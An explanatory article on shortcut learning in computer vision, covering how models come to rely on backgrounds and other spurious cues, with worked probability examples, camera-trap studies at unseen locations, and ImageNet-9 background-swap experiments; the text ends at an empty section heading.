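# Shortcut learning in vision models: how narrow training scenes teach reliance on backgrounds, lighting and clutter

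## What a shortcut is and why a vision model learns one

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its training task with a rule that depends on an incidental feature of the training data and stops working when that feature changes. In computer vision, the incidental feature is often the scene around an object. A model that learned to recognise cows from pictures taken on pasture may rely heavily on the grass, and nobody will see this in its score until they test it on a cow somewhere else, such as a beach. Researchers have many names for the problem, including dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. It affects language models and medical imaging as well as photographs and robot cameras.

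Vision models do several jobs. A classifier names what an image shows. A detector finds where an object is in an image, and usually names it too. A policy turns camera images, often together with a written instruction, into robot movements. Classifiers, detectors and those policies that learn from recorded demonstrations all acquire their behaviour in much the same way. Developers collect a fixed set of images, each with its right answer (a name, a box around the object, a movement of the arm), and choose a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for one image. Training then adjusts the model's internal weights to lower the average loss over the set. For n images x₁ … xₙ with answers y₁ … yₙ, a model f with weights w and a loss ℓ, that average is

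R(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f_w(xᵢ)).

Each training step computes the gradient of this quantity, usually on a small random batch of images, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the quantity. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustment.

The loss formula doesn't refer to cows, so a rule based on the grass has the same average loss as a rule based on the animal if both get the same number of answers right with the same confidence.

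The standard definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). It is a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. A decision rule is whatever relation between input and output the trained model computes. In a photo of a cow on grass, the grass is an irrelevant cue, meaning a feature of the image (such as background, lighting or camera angle) that does not determine the right answer. The link between grass and the answer "cow" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training pictures but not in general. A shortcut relies on such a correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that many machine-learning papers call the shortcut feature itself a "confounder", although the word has a different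 meaning in causal statistics.

### Why an ordinary test set hides the shortcut

Standard practice is to shuffle the collected images, train on most of them and hold the rest back for testing. This is an in-distribution test, meaning that the test images are new but come from the same source. It catches overfitting, where a model has memorised its training images and fails on new ones, but it cannot catch a shortcut, because the held-back images contain the same correlations as the training images.

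Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem. They trained a small fully connected network (three layers, with every unit linked to every unit in the next layer) to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify these images by at least three rules: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules also work on new images from the same source, so testing on those images can't show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues put the shapes in other positions, the network's performance dropped to random guessing, so it had been using location. A test on images from a different source, or with new pairings of object and surroundings, is called an out-of-distribution test. The generalisation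 gap is the difference between a model's score on that test and its score on images from the same source as its training data.

The toy problem also shows how shortcuts differ from other rules a model might learn. Only some of the rules that fit the training images also pass an in-distribution test, and fewer still, including the intended rule, pass an out-of-distribution test as well. Shortcuts pass the in-distribution test but fail the out-of-distribution one. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine. A classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make a fair guess without learning much about pneumonia.

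Researchers can therefore expose a shortcut by deliberately breaking the correlation. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) prioritizes accuracy on images whose cues conflict, such as an object of one class under a texture from another. It also includes images with either the texture or the object suppressed, because conflict tests alone can give too simple a picture of what a model relies on.

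One can also state the condition on the data exactly. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, treat an image as the product of two groups of factors. The factors u matter to the task (which animal it is or, for a robot, where the object lies and what the instruction asks for). The factors v are everything else, such as background and viewpoint. Only u determines the answer y, so p(y | u, v) = p(y | u). An opportunity for a shortcut exists when the two groups are dependent in the training data:

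p(u, v) ≠ p(u) · p(v).

Since u determines the answer and v is correlated with u, v also carries information about the answer. Mutual information measures how much, and Xing and colleagues apply it to robot datasets. This correlation is a property of the data, and a given network may or may not use v. One can test this by holding u fixed, changing v, and seeing whether the output changes.

### A case where the shortcut is the best rule

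Suppose a collection of 20,000 pictures is half cows and half camels. In 95% of them the background matches the animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand. Cows on grass therefore make up 47.5% of the pictures, compared with 25% if background and animal were independent. The model can also use the animal's shape, but this cue is right only 90% of the time because some animals are far away or behind a bush. We assume that, for each kind of animal, the two cues go wrong independently of each other.

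Under that assumption, Bayes' rule combines the cues by adding their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p contributes ln(p / (1 − p)) in favour of the animal it points to.

- Background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94
- Shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

For a cow on grass with a cow-like shape, the total is 5.14, which gives a probability above 0.99 for cow. For a cow on sand with the same shape, the total is 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, which gives a probability of about 0.32, so the best possible rule classifies it as a camel.

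Counting gives the same result. Of the 10,000 cows, 500 stand on sand, and the shape cue correctly indicates a cow for 450 of them. Of the 10,000 camels, 9,500 stand on sand, and the shape cue wrongly indicates a cow for 950 of them. So of the 1,400 pictures with sand and a cow-like shape, 450 show a cow.

The shortcut is optimal on the training distribution, so a perfect training procedure would find it. When background and shape disagree, the background is the stronger evidence, so the optimal classifier gives the same answers as a rule that uses only the background. On test pictures from the training distribution, that rule scores 95%, while a rule that uses only the shape scores 90%. On pictures where each animal stands on grass half the time and on sand half the time, the background rule drops to 50% and the shape rule stays at 90%.

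More varied training scenes would weaken the background cue. If the collectors had gone to more places, so that the background matched in only 80% of pictures, the background's log-odds would shrink to 1.39. A cow on sand would then score +0.81, which is a 0.69 probability of cow. The turning point is a match rate of 90%, where the two cues are equally reliable, and at 50% the background contributes nothing.

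When the true feature and the shortcut feature are correlated in the data, a statistically optimal classifier would rely partly on the shortcut. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts only the reliance beyond that optimum as bias.

Trained networks do rely on the background more than the best rule would, and the cow example cannot explain why. The example assumes a shape cue that is wrong one time in ten. If shape were always right, its log-odds would be infinite and the best rule would ignore the background. In a clear photograph, the animal's shape is nearly always enough to identify it, yet trained networks still rely on the grass.

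### Why training favours the easy cue

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they could separately control how well a cue predicts the label and how hard it is to use. They measured difficulty by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of the cue. A linear cue needs one piece. In their 7-slab cue, positive and negative examples lie in seven alternating bands, so the boundary needs six.

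In the most telling of these datasets, each example has 50 coordinates. One is a noisy linear cue, which can give at most 95% accuracy on its own. Each of the other 49 is a 7-slab cue that predicts the label perfectly. Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers, trained in the ordinary way, reached a test accuracy of 94% to 95%. When Shah and colleagues scrambled the linear cue across examples and left the other 49 intact, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level. When they removed the linear cue before training, the same networks learned the complex cues and reached 100%, so the networks were large enough and had enough data to learn them. With the linear cue present, tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Training accuracy was 98% to 100%, more than the linear cue alone allows, which suggests that the networks memorised many of the examples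 that the linear cue gets wrong instead of learning the complex cues.

Shah and colleagues call this simplicity bias, and they found it with images too. They glued a handwritten digit (from the MNIST collection) to a small colour photograph (from CIFAR-10), always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks scored 100% using only the digit, and swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their output. Yet one of the four, when trained on the photographs alone, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. The result may be less absolute than it first appeared. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on the same task, a method that treats the top-ranked spectral components as the most important features can find networks that do use the photograph.

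Networks learn shortcuts partly because gradient descent favors simple cues. A simple cue pushes the weights in a consistent direction on nearly every example, so the weights that read it grow steadily, while the pushes from a complex cue fluctuate. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) calls the result starvation, because once the simple cue accounts for most of the labels, little error remains to drive learning of anything else. In its experiments on images where texture determines the class, networks came to rely on a few coarse, low-frequency components even though the many fine ones predicted better. Shah and colleagues prove a version of the effect for a simplified dataset with d coordinates, in which a linear cue and a 3-slab cue both predict the label perfectly. After training, the weight on the linear cue is roughly √d times the weight on the 3-slab cue.

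Simplicity in this sense is only one way for a cue to be easy. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their synthetic data, the true feature was right 90% of the time. They then amplified a less reliable feature, which amounts to making it larger or repeating it across the input. With enough amplification, networks relied more on that feature than on the true one. This bias grew with network depth and was nearly absent in purely linear models.

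Their theory gives the terms of the trade. For a wide two-layer network with the common ReLU activation, and under several simplifying approximations, the network leans towards feature 1 when

a₁²μ₁² > a₂²μ₂²,

where a is the availability of a feature and μ rises with its predictivity. A cue with half the μ wins if it has more than twice the a.

Backgrounds are available in this way because they fill most of the picture. Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of size with images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape gave a clue to the label. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable clue. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, the same type of network relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. Its accuracy on mismatched birds and backgrounds improved when the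 experimenters shrank the background or removed its colour. The bird results suggest that the effect is not just a product of toy data like the circle and square.

Two other lines of theory reach a similar conclusion. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse linear networks and find that, when one cluster of similar examples outnumbers the others, the shortcut corresponds to the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which keep a large influence on the output even after training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) links shortcuts to high-variance features, which networks pick up early in training. In a set of red and green digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time, the difference between the red and green averages alone accounted for 25.43% of the variation in the pixels.

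*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) argues that whether more data cures shortcut learning depends on what the data contain. It treats learning as compression, where the goal is to minimize the length of a rule plus the length of the list of labels that the rule fails to predict. A complex rule takes longer to write down, but its length is fixed, whereas a simpler rule's list of exceptions grows with the number of images. With enough exceptions, the complex rule gives the shorter total. So if the training set has no exceptions, because every cow stands on grass, another million pictures of the same kind will change nothing. Geirhos and colleagues had already observed that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset merely grows by some orders of magnitude.

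### Architecture, pretraining and learning rate

If models tend to rely on features that are easy to extract, different network designs should learn different shortcuts. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it starts from local patterns, wherever they occur. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, usually labels each patch with a code for its position, and passes information between all the patches.

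In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared convolutional networks, vision transformers and fully connected networks by adding a shortcut to every training image, a white patch of 4×4 pixels whose location depended on the class. The patch covers 1.6% of a 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 photograph. On four small datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10), the networks were nearly perfect when tested on images with the patch and much less accurate on images without it. The vision transformers lost the most accuracy and the convolutional networks the least, with the fully connected networks in between. Longer training increased the dependence on the patch.

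Geirhos and colleagues noted that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking the location shortcut in their star-and-moon problem. With the planted patches, convolutional networks resisted a location cue better than the other networks but still lost accuracy, which suggests that practical convolutional networks are less prone to location shortcuts but not immune to them.

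Position codes may be to blame, since they give a transformer the same information that the patch location encodes, but the evidence here doesn't settle the question. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) tested transformers without position codes but described the outcome inconsistently. According to the summary, these transformers in particular almost entirely ignored the real image features. According to the results section, they did better than ordinary transformers and came close to the convolutional networks.

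The ranking itself does not hold everywhere. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, started from networks that had already trained on a large general image collection and fine-tuned them on birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They report accuracy on the worst-served combination of bird and background:

| Pretraining collection | Vision transformer (base size) | Convolutional network (R50x3) |
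| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images) | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) | 44.6% | 60.3% |

The transformer is clearly ahead when trained on the larger collection, despite having well under half as many parameters, but clearly behind when trained on the smaller one. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to better generalisation from the few training pictures in which the background does not match the bird, and they find that the advantage weakens when such pictures are scarce. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks (2025)* also reports that shortcut learning is worse in models trained from scratch than in fine-tuned ones. Suhail and Sethi's result is therefore best taken as a finding about small datasets with a perfectly reliable shortcut, and is a weak guide to large pretrained models.

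The evidence on learning rate appears to conflict. Suhail and Sethi found that a high learning rate increased reliance on the patch, which agrees with Geirhos and colleagues, who wrote that large rates favour simple patterns shared across examples. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that high rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across a wide range of datasets and networks. On coloured digits, the choice of learning rate changed accuracy on balanced test data by about 4 percentage points for a fully connected network and about 31 for ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network.

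Barsbey and colleagues propose a mechanism that may resolve the conflict. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut whatever the learning rate. A large learning rate makes its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Suppose one training image in 40 breaks the correlation, as in their coloured digits. When the network's outputs favour the shortcut answer by a margin of 1 (in log-odds), these counterexamples account for about 10% of the total loss. At a margin of 5, they account for about 95%. The gradient then comes almost entirely from the counterexamples and pushes the network away from the shortcut.

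All this requires counterexamples. In Suhail and Sethi's data, the patch matched the class in every training image, so training never penalized confidence in the shortcut, and a higher learning rate only entrenched it sooner. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it still needs a direct test that varies the share of counterexamples and the learning rate together.

### The objection that context is useful

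Using the background is often sensible, because cows stand on grass more often than on sand. People use context too. Geirhos and colleagues say that people react faster when an object appears where they expect it, but that missing context hurts their answers much less than it hurts a network's. For example, a person still recognises a cow on a beach.

No cue is bad in itself, as the objection says. In the cow and camel example, let q be the share of pictures with a matching background where the classifier will be used. The background rule is then right with probability q and the shape rule with probability 0.90, so the background rule is the better choice only when q is above 0.90. The training images carry no information about whether the correlation will hold where the model is deployed, so someone has to know the place or test the model there.

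A classifier that serves only one camera bolted to a tree can rely on the background at little risk, because the background stays the same until someone moves the camera. Relying on it becomes risky when the owner installs the same classifier on a camera in the next valley, where the background is different.

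## Animal recognition at camera locations the model has not seen

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take pictures automatically when triggered by heat or motion. Each camera stays in one place, so thousands of its pictures share almost the same background, and no photographer chooses the moment or the framing. Researchers can therefore measure how much accuracy a model loses when the location changes but the kinds of animals stay the same. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) set out to measure this in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*.

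The paper by Beery and colleagues opens with three photographs of cows and the labels that Clarifai, a commercial tagging service, gave them. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third photograph, also by the water, got "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are too few to measure the effect, so the researchers built a dataset to do so.

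### Ten cameras for training, ten held back

The Caltech Camera Traps collection has 243,187 images from 140 locations. For the experiment, Beery and colleagues randomly picked 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images in total. Each image shows either no animal or one of 15 kinds of animal (a single species such as the coyote, or a group such as birds). Because the locations are all in one region, the plants and animals are similar across them.

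Beery and colleagues took their training images from ten locations. They used nine other locations only for testing, and one more to help decide when to stop training. At the ten training locations, they trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days. They alternated days because splitting the images at a single date made the test harder, as vegetation and animals change with the seasons. This left 13,553 images for training, 15,827 for testing at familiar locations and 23,275 for testing at new ones.

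The classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Its training used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, here made by cropping, mirroring and distorting the colours. The table gives the share of images for which the network's top prediction was the wrong animal. A camera trap takes up to five frames each time it is triggered, at about one per second. Some rows use only the frame with the highest-confidence prediction.

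| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations | Relative increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image, single frame | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
| Whole image, most confident frame | 17.70% | 34.53% | 95% |
| Crop around the animal, single frame | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |
| Crop around the animal, most confident frame | 7.06% | 15.77% | 123% |

If anything, the figures for new locations overstate the network's performance, because Beery and colleagues used the one new camera they had set aside to choose the version they expected to do best at new locations. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so they think a different mix is unlikely to explain the drop in performance.

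### What the cropping control shows

Removing the background should reduce error if the network relied on it. Beery and colleagues tested this by training and testing on images cropped to boxes that human annotators had drawn around each animal. Error fell at all locations, but it was still more than twice as high at new locations as at those seen in training.

Cropping roughly halved the gap between the two error rates in percentage points, from 22.0 to 11.4, which matters to a biologist who has to correct the wrong labels. As a ratio, however, the gap grew slightly. If the scenery outside the box were the main cause of the failures, cropping should have brought the two error rates close together. Cropping also enlarges the animal. The network takes in a square of 299×299 pixels, so a distant animal that would be a small patch in the whole frame fills the square when cropped. Some of the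 improvement probably comes from that magnification.

Several possible causes therefore remain. A rectangular crop still includes some grass or rock in its corners. Cameras differ in light source (infrared or white flash), angle and how close the animals pass. Poses also differ. In one failure at a new location, the network classified a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84. In another, it classified a bobcat as a cat in all three frames, which looks more like confusion between similar animals than an error caused by the background.

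The background could still be a shortcut here, because each location has its own mix of species. A network that recognises the location can use it to predict the animal, much as the X-ray classifier in the previous section could predict pneumonia from the hospital. Beery and colleagues' experiment establishes a generalisation gap but leaves its cause partly open, because they never changed the background while keeping the animal the same. Later papers often treat the background explanation as settled. For instance, *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) attributes the loss of accuracy at new locations largely to fixed backgrounds that models learn to exploit.

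Some of the gap may not come from training. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) ran CLIP, a general model that matches images to text, on crops from the same two test sets without training it on any of the cameras. CLIP was right on 39.14% of the images from the familiar locations and 34.67% of those from the new ones, so the nine test cameras at the new locations seem to be somewhat harder for a model trained on neither set.

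### Why finding an animal transferred better than naming it

Beery and colleagues also trained two versions of the detector Faster R-CNN, each with a different underlying network. They counted a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

The score for detectors is mean average precision. A detector gives each box a confidence, and the user sets the threshold above which a box counts. Raising the threshold lets in fewer false boxes but misses more animals. Precision is the share of accepted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of animals found. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so a detector scores 100% if it ranks every true box above every false one. When there are several classes, the score is the mean of their average precisions.

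On single frames, the two versions scored 77.1% and 77.6% at familiar locations and 70.2% and 71.4% at new ones. The gap almost disappeared when Beery and colleagues kept only the most confident detection in each sequence, with scores of 84.8% and 86.2% at familiar locations and 84.1% and 85.4% at new ones. When the classifier used sequences in the same way, it still made more than twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones.

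Beery and colleagues trace many of the detector's mistakes to difficult frames, in which the animal is dark, blurred, tiny, camouflaged, too close to the camera or half hidden by a bush. The detector does worse on single frames from new locations than on those from its training locations, and they infer that it handles difficult frames better at the training locations. A second or two later the same animal may be in the open, and the detector then finds it even at a new location.

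A clearer frame helps less with identifying the species than with locating the animal, possibly because the background at a fixed camera stays the same wherever the animal stands, and even after it has left. The background therefore carries little information about where the animal is but a good deal about which species is likely, so a detector has less to gain than a classifier from relying on it. Locating an animal is probably also easier to learn, because pictures of any species help teach a model to tell animals from rocks, while only the few pictures of a rare species teach it to identify that species.

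The comparison is limited because mean average precision and classification error are different scales. The detector also needed more work, because when it was set to find 95% of the animals, only 1% of the boxes it accepted were correct.

### More images and more locations

More training images from the same locations improved accuracy at new locations only slightly. In supplementary tests, Beery and colleagues trained the crop classifier on a quarter, half and all of the images from each training location. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%, respectively. (The last figure is three points above the 80.4% implied by the main experiment, so the runs must have differed in some way.) Doubling the images from half to all added only 0.4 points. This fits the compression argument of Kasetty and colleagues, since the extra images came from the same ten places.

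Beery and colleagues also estimated how many training images it would take to close the gap with more data alone. On cropped images, a species with 500 training images had the same error at familiar locations as a species with 10,000 had at new ones. The estimate is rough because it comes from straight lines that fit the points loosely (an average r² of 0.261), and 10,000 images of one species would be most of the training set.

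Adding training locations made surprisingly little difference. Beery and colleagues trained models on 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 locations, and performance at new locations was stable once there were more than two. In the cow and camel example, by contrast, more varied scenes weakened the background cue straight away. Perhaps ten backgrounds are still few enough for a network to learn each one, along with the animals that visit it. They expected the gap between familiar and new locations to narrow only with far more than ten. Researchers have since trained robots in many rooms and measured how the number of rooms affects this gap.

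### A general detector followed by a local classifier

The practical remedy relied on the finding that detection generalizes well to new locations. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, split the work between two models. The first, which became known as MegaDetector, learned from images from many regions to find animals without identifying their species, and it also finds species that were not in its training data. Each project trains the second model, a classifier, on crops of its own animals with its own species labels.

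The team tried the detector on 4.8 million images from the Idaho Department of Fish and Game. Measured against human labels of whether an animal was present, its average precision ranged from 0.885 to 0.988 across six regions of the state. The project's owner estimated that it spared people from looking at about 80% of the images, most of them empty. The detector did well on snow, although its training set contained no camera-trap pictures with snow. It mistook branches and rocks for animals, but a rock stays in the same place in every frame, so the team could use the fixed background to remove such errors by deleting boxes that kept reappearing in one position.

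In the 2018 results, error on crops still more than doubled at new locations, so Beery, Morris and Yang are too hopeful when they argue that with crops the classifier need only deal with animal pixels. Their remedy also uses local labels, which help because a classifier trained on images from the region where it will work faces a much smaller change of scene. For species classification in Idaho, their paper reports only that preliminary results were promising.

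A newer study suggests that adapting a model to a new region does not take many local labels. Fergus fine-tuned an existing European classifier on 28 classes of British animals and ran it on the animals MegaDetector detected. Trained on a tenth of the 42,719 crops, about 150 per class on average, the classifier did about as well on British citizen-science pictures as when trained on all of them. This agrees with the 2018 finding that more images helped little, although the classifier here had already been trained to recognize European wildlife.

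### Accuracy at new sites in 2025 and 2026

The usual benchmark for new camera locations is now iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap images from around the world. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the standard version as having two test sets, one of new images from the training cameras and one of images from cameras not used in training. The main score is macro F1. F1 combines precision and recall for each species, and macro F1 is the plain average over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Macro F1 can be far lower than accuracy. On images from unseen cameras, one fine-tuned CLIP model in *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) had an accuracy of 72.2% but a macro F1 of only 41.9.

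*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports scores at both familiar and unseen cameras for a smaller CLIP model. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 47.2 at familiar cameras and 35.6 at unseen ones. The paper's own method lets fine-tuning strengthen or weaken visual features that the model already used for an image, and penalises it for activating new ones. This raised the scores to 49.6 and 38.1, but the gap stayed at about 11.5 points. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 8.7 at the familiar cameras and 11.0 at the unseen ones. This suggests that the gap came from the training, although scores that low are weak evidence.

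Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Needs Labels?*, report a considerably higher score of 52.9 at unseen cameras, with a larger model and a different procedure. They adapted the model to camera-trap images without species labels, then froze it and trained only a small classifier on top. During adaptation, they measured how well the model's internal features revealed the time of day, and reversed the training signal so that the features revealed less of it. In the same comparison, fine-tuning the whole model on species labels did worse than leaving it frozen. Beery and colleagues had tried a similar reversal in 2018 to hide the location, but it brought no improvement. The effect of such a reversal seems to depend on which information is hidden and from which model.

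Santamaria and colleagues trained several newer models on the training locations from the original 2018 test, using only images in which MegaDetector had found an animal. The best was WildCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned for camera traps. Its error was 8.3% at familiar locations and 15.5% at new ones, compared with 8.1% and 19.6% for the 2018 crops. The images are not quite the same, but eight years of better models seem to have cut the error at new locations by about a fifth, with almost no change at familiar ones.

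Their own model, WildIng, addresses a bigger move, from the Serengeti to the American Southwest. It relies partly on words, on the theory that a description of an animal stays the same when the scenery changes. One language model writes descriptions of each species, and a vision-language model describes the animal in each crop. WildIng then compares the species descriptions with both the crop itself and its description, and averages the two similarities:

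S = α · (similarity to the image) + (1 − α) · (similarity to the image's description),

with α = 0.5. The species with the highest S is the answer. After training on the Serengeti, WildIng was right on 50.06% of images from one group of American cameras and 39.96% from the other, all of them new to it. The general model underneath it, Long-CLIP, had reached 42.41% and 37.55% without seeing the Serengeti, so the gain on the second group was small. It also depended on which language model wrote the species descriptions. With three alternatives to ChatGPT, accuracy on the second group fell to between 20% and 23%.

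Training in one place can even make a model worse in another. A CLIP model with a small trained add-on reached 84.77% on the Serengeti but only 16.17% on the second American group, compared with 34.67% for plain CLIP. Scenery doesn't explain all of this difference, since the two datasets also have different species.

Regional classifiers paired with a general animal detector have done much better. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested four systems on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, taken from datasets he had not used to build his own models. MegaDetector followed by a classifier for 33 kinds of African animal named the species correctly in 90.1% of images. Accuracy ranged only from 89.4% to 91.3% across savanna, desert and woodland, which is evidence against heavy reliance on one habitat's background. Two detectors trained on the same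 regional images to find and name animals in a single step scored about 55%, mainly because they found no animal in about a quarter of the test images. The two-step system also benefited from what MegaDetector and the pretrained classifier had learned from other data, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating detection and classification.

The fourth system was SpeciesNet, a global model trained on more than 65 million images. It detected an animal in 97.7% of the pictures but named the right species in 53.0%. In another 31.7% it gave a correct but broader label, such as the cattle family for a buffalo. Fergus counted these as wrong because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. Counting them as right would raise SpeciesNet's score to about 85%, so much of its shortfall comes from labels that were too broad rather than incorrect. Fergus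 was also testing his own model, so independent tests would be useful.

Recognising animals in other regions remains hard. In *SatoyamaCT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) collected 12,642 crops from three areas of rural Japan, three quarters of them infrared pictures taken at night. In one area, Wakayama, a performance gap of 16 to 27 percentage points persisted across four pretrained models and several methods designed to ignore differences between places. MegaDetector had made the crops, so good detection was not enough to identify the animals reliably. Letting the model abstain did help. Accuracy on the Wakayama images rose from 59.3% to 81.5% when the model classified only the half it was most confident about and left the rest for a human expert.

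Performance also varies widely between new cameras, which an average conceals. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a general model for biology, on 546 camera traps without adapting it to any of them. They gave it the list of species to expect at each trap. It scored above 90% at 161 traps and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. Predicting which of these groups a new site will fall into is still an open problem.

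Even at a fixed camera, the scene changes as plants grow, snow falls and animals migrate. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a camera trap's past pictures and tested it on the next period, average accuracy over 20 traps dropped from 75.8% to 53.2%. They attribute the drop to both the changing scenes and the small, unbalanced samples of animals from each period. A gentler form of fine-tuning, with extra weight on rare species, raised the average to 82.2%.

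## ImageNet classifiers tested on other backgrounds and angles

The camera-trap results did not show how much of the lost accuracy was due to the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured the background's effect separately by putting new backgrounds behind the same objects. They used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that became the standard dataset for training and testing image classifiers.

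### How ImageNet-9 separates objects from backgrounds

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them very narrow. Xiao and colleagues created the ImageNet-9 dataset by merging several hundred of them into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

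To make altered versions, the team started from pictures in which annotators had drawn exactly one box around the object. The GrabCut algorithm picked out the object's pixels, and the team manually removed test images with bad cut-outs. To get an empty background, they took the largest strip of the picture outside the box and repeated it where the object had been. They avoided neural networks, which could have filled the hole more convincingly but might have learned that a missing patch of a flower usually contains an insect and added one. Finally, they pasted objects onto the empty backgrounds of other pictures.

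| Version | Object | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with repeated background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a picture of the next class in a fixed order |

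They also assembled IN-9L, a training set about four times as large, from all the ImageNet pictures of these classes, including those without boxes.

### The background gap

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background by comparing two of these versions:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Both versions place the object on a background from a different picture. The background fits the object's class in Mixed-Same but carries no information about the class in Mixed-Rand. The table shows the results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other on only the nine broad classes from IN-9L.

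| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on IN-9L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same, rather than with the original photographs, largely cancels out the damage done by pasting, because both sets contain pasted images. Pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes a trace of the old background around the object, a problem that engineers also face when they paste objects into scenes to train detectors. The first network lost 13.9 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Same, even though the new background came from the right class. Measured from the original photographs, the two networks lost 19.9 and 20.7 points on Mixed-Rand, which would have made them look about equally dependent on backgrounds.

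The gap between accuracy on matching and random backgrounds ranged from 12.6 to 22.0 points across five network designs trained on IN-9L, and from 6.0 to 13.6 points across five trained on all of ImageNet. The ResNet-50 networks from the two groups did about equally well with random backgrounds, so the ImageNet network has the smaller gap because a matching background helped it less. It also did much worse on backgrounds with no object.

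Xiao and colleagues could not explain this difference. They tested whether telling apart many similar classes forces a network to look at the object, but training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, using the same pictures, shrank the gap by only 2.3 points. They also tested whether ImageNet's larger number of pictures was responsible. Across training sets from a quarter of the size of ImageNet-9 to four times its size, more pictures raised accuracy on every test but hardly changed the gap. More pictures had not helped the camera-trap classifier much either.

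### What a background can do alone

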